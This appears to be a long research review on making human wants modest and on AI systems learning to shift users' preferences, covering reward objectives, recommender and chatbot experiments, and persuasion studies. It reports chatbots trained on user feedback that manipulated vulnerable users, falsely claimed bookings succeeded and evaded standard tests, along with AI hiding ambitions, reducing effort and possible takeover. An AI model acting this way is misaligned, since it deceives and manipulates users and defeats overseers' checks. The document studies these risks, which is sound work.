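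Redwood Research acknowledges that an AI might hide more ambitious goals, which could gain influence over its behaviour once its modest wants were satisfied. It might also be overconfident about its chances, or disbelieve the promise. It might put less effort into its work, and training it to try harder could leave it dissatisfied with payments that used to be enough, as happens to people on the hedonic treadmill. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences, though it reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one of two attempts. The proposal is "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity might take control anyway.

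Redwood Research would satisfy wants that an AI already has, whereas the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have suggested giving AI systems wants that are easier to satisfy. An AI that valued resources as Ann does would demand more than anyone could pay to give up even a small chance of seizing everything, while an AI more like Ben would accept a small payment. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train this disposition into language models. They aimed for an agent that values x dollars at −e^(−0.01x), a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Such an agent prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5. Because the curve flattens, a 1 per cent chance of even the largest prize is worth at most about a dollar to the agent.

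Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of an agent with this character and trained four models to behave as if they had the description in front of them. The models became substantially more risk-averse. For two of them, the best versions made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time when the question format changed, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on gambles in the original format. But all four models also came to favour immediate rewards more strongly, which was unintended, and one became too cautious about borderline gambles. The models were choosing between imaginary sums, so nobody knows whether the same training would restrain an AI with a real opportunity to seize resources.

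These proposals extend the reasoning in the satiation example, but they also weaken the case for changing people. If developers can get much of the benefit by making AI systems easier to satisfy, they have less reason to ask people to want less.

### The people who stay ambitious

Suppose a programme to make people's wants modest works on all but one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, that leaves eight thousand people like Ann. Conflict over resources would still fall a great deal, because most people would have stopped competing. But the danger from gambling might hardly fall at all, because it depends on the most reckless person with access to a powerful AI, whose project could ruin everybody even if everyone else would have turned it down.

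If most people want little, that may even leave more for someone who wants a lot. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that if people could claim resources beyond the solar system on a first-come, first-served basis, control of them might go to the tiny number of people most willing and able to grab them.

A majority with modest wants could pass laws against this. A limit on dangerous AI projects wouldn't deprive them of anything they wanted, so they should find it easier to agree on one than people like Ann would. Ann would also struggle to find investors, staff and customers among people who already had enough. But the majority would have to care enough to enforce the limit year after year against people determined to get around it. Enforcement can be expensive, and it takes some ambition, so few people who followed Epicurus's advice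 to live out of public view would make good regulators.

### Good enough or nearly the best

Even if modest wants made a safe future more likely, they might also make that future worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, or "eutopia", which they define as one with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. A mostly great future has at least 50 per cent. They measure value by comparing futures with gambles, so a future has half the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best one and extinction. They call a moral view easygoing if it implies that a wide range of futures are close to the best, and fussy if it implies that only a narrow range are.

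They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. One reason is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a serious failure in one ruins the total. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor scores 0.5 but the average future scores only about 0.03.

Modest wants make people easygoing only if the value of a future depends entirely on people getting what they want. Almost any prosperous future would satisfy Ben, but if its value depends on anything else, his modest wants don't make a good future easier to reach, and wants like his make people less likely to notice that they have fallen short. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves mention the danger that people might engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, to be satisfied with "tragically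 mediocre circumstances".

Putting a ceiling on the value of good things doesn't reliably make a view easygoing either. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that caps the value of good things and counts bad things separately. They calculate that if a civilisation spread across the 10²² stars within reach, using one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad could prevent its future from being mostly great on this view. People can have a similar combination of wants. Someone who needs only a small house but wants no cruelty anywhere has one want that is easy to satisfy and another that is almost impossible to satisfy.

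Modest wants are probably easiest to defend against the demand for a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live much as they like, without war and with very little animal suffering. If we value resources as Ann does, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than this utopia for certain. They admit that such views can seem fanatical, and that futures far short of the best might still be wonderful. Ben would take the utopia, and most people would probably agree.

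Moorhouse and MacAskill think we could still reach a great future even if it is a narrow target. The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet powered flight is common because people designed for it. The comparison also suggests a problem with making people's wants more modest. People designed aircraft because they wanted to fly, and people who were content with the common-sense utopia would have little reason to look for anything better.

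## How an AI built to satisfy people can learn to change them

If people with modest wants are easier to serve, an AI system that is rewarded for satisfying people can gain by making their wants modest. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Russell and three colleagues, gives an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant learns to soothe her. She ends up truly satisfied, eating fast food without guilt.

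The assistant earns its reward when the outcome x falls within W, the set of outcomes that would satisfy Alice. It earns the same reward whether it changes x or changes W. The assistant tries many behaviors during training, which strengthens the ones that score well, so it can learn to change W without planning to manipulate anyone.

An objective creates an influence incentive if the system scores best by changing the user's preferences. The new preferences could be modest, but they could also be stronger, more predictable, or directed at something the system has in large supply.

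### A model in which preferences can move

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps H, called the horizon.

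A dynamic-reward Markov decision process lets it change. It has five parts, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, so far as these affect how the person judges what happens. A single state of mind is θ.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state of mind θ′, if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ.
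- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to the step from s to s′ by way of a.

The system's actions can now change the person as well as the world, and a single event can have several scores. Alice may score the same hamburger differently today and next year. The model doesn't specify which of these scores counts, so a designer has to add an objective U(ξ), which gives a total score to a whole history ξ of states of the world, states of mind and actions.

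Θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate the three. Some changes that the model represents as changes in the reward function would therefore only be updates in Russell's sense, such as Alice learning that a food is healthier than she thought.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. In that state he scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but once converted he scores it at +100.

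Suppose the system adds up the score Bob gives at each step. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An appendix gives an example with the same mathematical structure in which the unconverted person scores being left alone at +10, so the totals for doing nothing are 10, 20 and 30. With that score, converting Bob is worse over one or two steps and better from three steps onward. Over H steps, the total is 100H − 200 for converting him and 10H for leaving him alone.

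Over three steps, Bob would score constant conspiracy theories at −300 in his natural state and at +300 once converted. No policy is best by both standards, a situation the paper calls normative ambiguity.

We can't justify trusting natural Bob by the numbers alone, because an example in the appendix has the same numbers and a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudge at first, but once she has some energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with the energetic Diana, but a formula that uses only the numbers can't permit the trainer while forbidding the conspiracy theories.

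Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the incentive to convert Bob extends to a class of similar cases. These have a finite number of states, no chance events and two possible states of mind, where the person starts in one and can never return to it after the system has moved them to the other. The unchanged and changed person each score the system by their own standards. If the best long-run average score the system can get from the changed person is higher by any fixed margin, then over a long enough horizon every best policy includes making the change. Any loss from making the change happens only once, while the higher average keeps adding to the system's total score.

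The theorem applies however the higher average comes about. The changed person may have a better life, or the same life and lower standards.

### Whose preferences should score the outcome?

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences they use for scoring. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps show how they differ. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

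| Objective | Preferences that score the outcome | What the system does to natural Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him, given three steps | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
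| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
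| ParetoUD | All that the system could bring about | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

**Present preferences.** Real-time reward resembles what many recommender systems maximise, because a click records what the user likes at the moment of clicking. It can favour converting Bob, and it can also favour a change that the person opposes in every state of mind. Suppose someone starts out scoring inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of this person prefer inaction. Over three steps, however, the system earns the most by influencing the person twice and then stopping, which gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving them alone. This happens because real-time reward counts points from every state of mind equally, so the system can earn more by turning the person into someone who gives higher scores.

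A myopic system looks only one step ahead, so it would never accept the initial loss needed to convert Bob. But it can still learn to influence people in ways that bring an immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned later, an effect that a system takes into account only if it has a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. If a recommender picks each video for its predicted effect on the length of the whole viewing session, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up behaving much as a long-horizon system would.

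**Final preferences.** One option is to score every step by the preferences the person has at the end, since people often judge better in hindsight. The usual method of training chatbots on human ratings works somewhat like this, because people rate an answer after reading it. But by the end, the system has had time to change the person's preferences. In Bob's case, converting him scores highest even over a single step, because the converted Bob rates that step at +100.

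**Initial preferences.** Judging the system by people's initial preferences removes its incentive to make them easier to please. But it also stops people from changing their minds. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he stops believing.

Satisfying people's original preferences doesn't prevent influence either. The assistant turns Derek into a poet because he wanted to be one at the start, and it keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always drinks one unit less than he wants. The system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to want three. He then drinks the amount he originally wanted but is more dissatisfied than before.

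**Uninfluenced preferences.** A system could instead use the preferences the person would have had at each moment if it had done nothing. This allows for the ways people normally change as they grow up, but Derek would have kept his ambition without the system's influence, so the system still pushes him into poetry. It also gets no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

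Constrained real-time reward uses the person's actual preferences and rules out every policy that alters how those preferences would otherwise have evolved. That protects both Bob and Derek. But nearly anything a useful assistant does might alter someone's preferences a little, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

**Privileged preferences.** If designers knew which preferences were correct, they could use those throughout. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster takes this approach. But somebody has to decide which preferences are correct, and even if they choose well, the system can still move the person away from those preferences. Derek's ambition may be admirable, for example, but he loses it when the system acts on it.

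### When every possible self has a veto

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, avoids choosing among a person's possible selves by requiring all of them to agree. A policy π passes the test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of θ and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another.

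This can permit real influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they had chosen, but both of them, and Taylor now, think that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career.

Bob is a harder case because natural Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory. The rule also stops Diana's trainer from nudging her off the couch, because her tired self objects. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in realistic settings. This problem should get worse as AI systems become more persuasive, because the more states of mind a system can produce, the more possible selves have a veto, including some that nobody would want to become.

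### Experiments on recommenders

These incentives matter in practice only if ordinary training produces systems that act on them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and items pointing in a similar direction pleased the user more. All the users started near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could please them more reliably. Users' tastes also drifted towards those that suited what they expected to see.

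They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the long run. They then scored users' choices by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under a recommender that picked items at random. A third recommender was also trained for the long run, but its objective gave equal weight to all three scores.

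| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes to one part of the circle. Judged by users' original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this shift but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a substantial loss for a company that depends on engagement.

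The penalised system unsurprisingly did well on scores that its training included. More usefully, a penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, without access to the true rules for how tastes changed. The scores in this case were 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The user model still had to assume a rule linking tastes to choices.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender of political content using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users early on, because later recommendations that matched their new opinions succeeded more reliably. A system that sees only clicks can learn to do this, because its recommendations affect opinions and opinions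 affect later clicks.

Both research groups built simulations in which influencing people would increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their setup for this reason and that real settings may differ. The experiments therefore show that a system can learn to influence people through standard training when it is rewarded for doing so, but not how common such incentives are on real platforms.

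### Experiments on chatbots

By 2024 the same question had arisen for language models, because companies were interested in training them directly on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had other language models play the users and give its responses a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards the responses these simulated users liked and away from those they disliked.

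In the four kinds of conversation tested, users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions. The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had succeeded or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. It left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

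In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. It could still tell them apart when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

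Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

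An AI that talks someone out of a trip because the booking tool is broken comes very close to making a want easier to satisfy. Most of the other behaviour is less direct evidence of an incentive to do this, since lying about a booking changes a belief and flattery mostly exploits wants that people already have. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training on up to ten exchanges was unstable and didn't make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want.

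A milder version of the problem soon appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model at the time, because the update flattered users too much. OpenAI said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Since then, simulated users have become a normal part of training. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which AI agents practise tasks, including persuasion, on language models that play sometimes vague or emotional users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with an agent's mistakes, and that agents can learn to win their approval without doing the task. It proposes training the simulated users to behave more like real ones.

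This is some reason to be cautious about the 2024 results, because a chatbot may partly have been exploiting oddities of the model that simulated its users. But people have exploitable habits too, and a more realistic simulator would reproduce them. Recommender researchers have also moved toward more realistic simulators. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models instead of hand-written rules of taste. These models keep a record of their choices and periodically update a profile of their preferences. However, simulations can't show how much AI systems change what real people want.

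Designers can also adjust people deliberately to suit the machine. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to state their preferences in the way a training method assumes they do. One method assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward collected in each, while another assumes that they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If people answer in the assumed way, the machine learns their goals more accurately. This is a small and fairly benign case of fitting people to alignment methods, since it aims to change only how people report what they want.

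### A target the machine can move

An AI that tries to learn and satisfy what people really value, instead of being rewarded for clicks and ratings, can still change what they value. Russell's three principles describe such an AI. It would have no reason to fake a booking, because its goal would be the trip itself and not the thumbs up. But it would aim to satisfy people's values whatever they turn out to be, and those values depend partly on upbringing, culture and experience, all of which a powerful AI would influence.

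A machine could keep the goal of satisfying human values while making those values simpler and easier to satisfy. Similarly, a sales manager whose goal is to meet the annual target, and who also sits on the committee that sets it, can argue for a lower target every year without ever changing goals. A standard argument holds that a machine will protect its goal from change, because with a different goal it would do less to achieve the present one. That doesn't prevent the machine from changing human values, since its goal stays the same.

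Making a machine uncertain about people's values, as Russell recommends, doesn't remove its freedom to change those values. If it expects to satisfy people more fully after the change, it may have a reason to bring the change about, and it will then see confirmation that they are content.

Several possible fixes have much the same problems as the objectives for Bob and Derek. The machine could use the values people held just before advanced AI arrived, for which there would be plenty of records. But those people would have had few considered views about technologies not yet invented. The machine could try to work out what people would value if AI had never affected them, but that becomes harder to define the longer people and machines live together. It could also average people's values over several decades, which would slow any drift without stopping it.

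The AI could also predict what people would come to value after much more learning and reflection. But people would learn partly from the machines' own discoveries and advice, so the prediction would depend on choices the machines had not yet made. It would also be extremely hard to compute, since small differences in a culture can grow into large ones.

Ruling out methods that plainly damage people, such as terror, lies or addiction, would considerably limit how the machine could change what people want. It could still lead them to a wide range of preferences, because people raised kindly and honestly in different societies grow up wanting quite different things. The instruction to satisfy human values gives the machine no basis for choosing among those preferences.

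### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran use control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a changing system, to make their proposal for governing preference change precise. At each time t, their model tracks the world x_t and the person's preferences θ_t and beliefs b_t. The AI's action a_t affects all three, as does the interaction structure m_t, which is how the system presents information and asks for responses. Designers and institutions control m_t.

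Preferences in this model have layers, from passing urges through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to lasting values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, as best it can estimate it, but it may use only policies that meet their five conditions, which the model turns into limits:

- Conflict between the person's layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a limit.
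- At the end of the period, the person's dissatisfaction with how things went stays below a limit.
- The person's preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences are not expected to grow.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it favours keeping the person's options open.

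The condition on distance does most to limit influence. Let Δ_t be the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline. The rule is that

Δ_0 + Δ_1 + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every t

where B is a total budget for influence and δ_max is a cap at any one time. Take doing nothing as the baseline for Bob, and count the distance between his two states of mind as 1. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A budget of 2 would prevent this, while a budget of 5 would allow it if δ_max were at least 1. The condition on factual errors offers separate protection, provided the conspiracy theories are false and someone can establish that.

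The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. If a music teacher's software leaves a pupil permanently 0.1 away from the baseline, it uses up a budget of 3 in thirty steps, even if the change happened only once and the pupil is glad of it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a good tutor would have produced the same love of music, the distance is zero and the software has used none of its budget. The choice of baseline can therefore matter more than the size of the budget.

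The choice of baseline would also largely decide whether a system could make people's wants more modest. A system that persuaded someone to want less using only true statements would cause no factual error. It might reduce the conflict between the person's urges and values, and the contented person would probably endorse the result, though that endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. The system would have had a large influence compared with an ordinary life full of advertising, but perhaps hardly any compared with a few years of conversation with Seneca.

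Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance, which they describe as modelling decisions that reflect value judgements. They don't claim that their five conditions are the only correct ones. They accept that comparing a person with how they would have been without intervention is a poor standard when that person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their framework makes these choices explicit, which is an advantage over a recommender whose designers never thought about them.

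But if nobody else makes the choices, the company that runs the system probably will, and it may profit from users who are easy to please. Users could set their own limits on the system's influence, and many might prefer that. The system would then have to be unable to affect those limits, because a person's view of how much influence is acceptable is itself a preference that the system could change.

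## How far can wants be changed?

An AI system may have an incentive to change what people want but not be very good at it. Making people's wants modest would require a large drop in how much they want, and the drop would have to last for years. Most recent experiments on AI influence measure things that are easier to change.

Suppose Nadia wants a large house. A chatbot persuades her that the government should tax large houses more heavily, which changes her opinion, but she may still want one just as much. On another day she talks to it about a job offer and, for half an hour, cares more about living near her sister than about the salary. Her priorities have changed for that decision, but they may be back to normal the next time she looks at houses for sale. For the proposal to work, her lasting wants would have to change, so that she stopped wanting the large house and still didn't want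 it five years later, when she could afford it and a friend had just bought one.

### Hints and open arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change opinions by slipping an argument into everyday conversations. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

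Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the 1-point shift includes zero, so the covert argument may have had no effect.

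The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw the argument. But the lack of opportunities wasn't the only limit on its influence. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most opportunities went on to see the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet their opinions changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up over time.

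A company that hoped to make its users' wants more modest would probably have more chances to influence them, since people ask chatbots about jobs, purchases and relationships more often than about basic income. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans hold firm views on it, and Nadia's wish for a house is likely to be firmer. Their users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. Arguing openly works much better, but only with people willing to have the conversation.

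### How long persuasion lasts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people in open conversation. The humans were online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader discussed a British policy question by text with someone who rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

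When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to persuade mainly by giving people a lot of information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

This method may work less well on wants. Many facts bear on what a policy will do, but few could settle how big a house Nadia should want. She might still want a smaller house after learning what a large one costs to heat. Russell would call that an update, since she already cared about her heating bills.

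In another of these experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something unrelated. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. Giving away real money is better evidence of a want than moving a slider, but the sum was small, and people decided straight after the conversation.

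Most of these effects disappeared within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 to divide about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount given.

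Two measurements can't show whether opinions drifted back slowly or mostly returned in the first few weeks, with a small part of the change lasting. The second possibility would suit the proposal better, because small lasting changes might add up over many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

Some evidence suggests that AI weakens convictions more easily than it strengthens them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's stated political views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days but showed no sign of raising it. This result may not extend to expensive ambitions, since Nadia could become less sure about housing policy and still want her house just as much.

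### Judgements about right and wrong

A moral judgement seems closer to a want than an opinion about policy does, because it concerns what a person cares about. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if below 5.

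The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and still differed from the original ratings two weeks later, when 47 people returned. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of those people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

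Teng and colleagues set up the chatbot in a way that nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Very high and very low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. They report that a further analysis ruled this out as the explanation for the change in ratings, but an experiment that pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing.

The larger problem is that people rated the same acts each time. Someone who becomes more forgiving of the manager may have heard a good excuse and still value fairness as much as before. Ratings of how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently, perhaps because the researchers had told the chatbot to try to change only how immoral people found the acts. Either way, a change in moral judgment that barely affects how severely people would punish the same act is narrower than a change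 in their values.

### Values during a single decision

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones compete. The personal side of the circle contains openness to change and self-enhancement (such as achievement and power). The social side contains conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (such as caring for others).

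The researchers asked 200 US adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in one that they and their partner like. After writing their advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them. They did this three times, each with a new dilemma. Before writing their second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

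Each person's score was their average rating for the personal values minus their average for the social ones. Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked to a chatbot moved towards the personal side by 0.31 to 0.43 points across the chatbots. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, based on the spread of scores before any AI was involved (0.84 points). On the next dilemma, which people answered in the same session without a chatbot, the difference had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. With only 50 people in each group, a small remaining effect could have gone undetected.

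Nearly all of the shift came from a rise in self-enhancement, and people's concern for others hardly changed. This works against the proposal, since people who give more weight to achievement and status are usually harder to satisfy. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots passed on the values of the Western, educated and wealthy populations they tend to resemble, but the experiment didn't test this. People who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma, so extra thinking time may have played a part.

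Psychologists were changing people's reported values long before chatbots existed. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to do this and generally produced small to medium effects. The methods, such as asking people to analyse their reasons for holding a value or reminding them of their own death, were much less subtle than a neutral conversation. In one experiment by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014), a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

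That result is the strongest evidence here that a short, deliberate intervention can change values for longer than a single decision. But four weeks is short compared with how long ambitions can last, and caring more about others doesn't make a person's wants modest.

A brief shift could matter even if it always wears off. If Nadia talks to a chatbot before every big decision, she may keep deciding by priorities she doesn't hold the rest of the time, and end up in a demanding job she never much wanted. An AI that tries to learn what she values may also record these temporary priorities if it asks her just after one of these conversations. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand, or checking again later.

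### Asking a chatbot what to value

In most of these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at ordinary use. It used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Among other things, the classifiers looked for "value judgement distortion potential", which arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI, so that its values could replace their own. In a moderate case, a user regularly asks for verdicts such as whether they are a good person. In a severe case, they might say they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

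Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate cases in about 1 in 210, and mild cases in about 1 in 70, or roughly 1 in 50 altogether. Sharma and colleagues use a hundred million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a chatbot, which would mean about 48,000 severe cases a day.

In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the judgement and seldom argued with it. Claude often judged somebody's character, for instance by calling a partner manipulative or toxic. The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements got a thumbs up more often than average, so training a chatbot on such ratings could reward it for making people's judgements for them. Ratings were well below average where there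 were signs that a user had actually made a judgement against their own values, but low ratings are unsurprising there because those signs often included the user expressing regret.

The study doesn't show that anybody's values changed. The classifiers processed one conversation at a time and, in the main sample, found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a distorted value judgement. Sharma and colleagues warn that this shouldn't reassure us, because people may not notice such a change or may never return to tell the chatbot about it. It is just as easy to infer a change that didn't happen. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave their partner may get an answer that fits the values they already had, and a transcript rarely contains enough information to tell whether it does.

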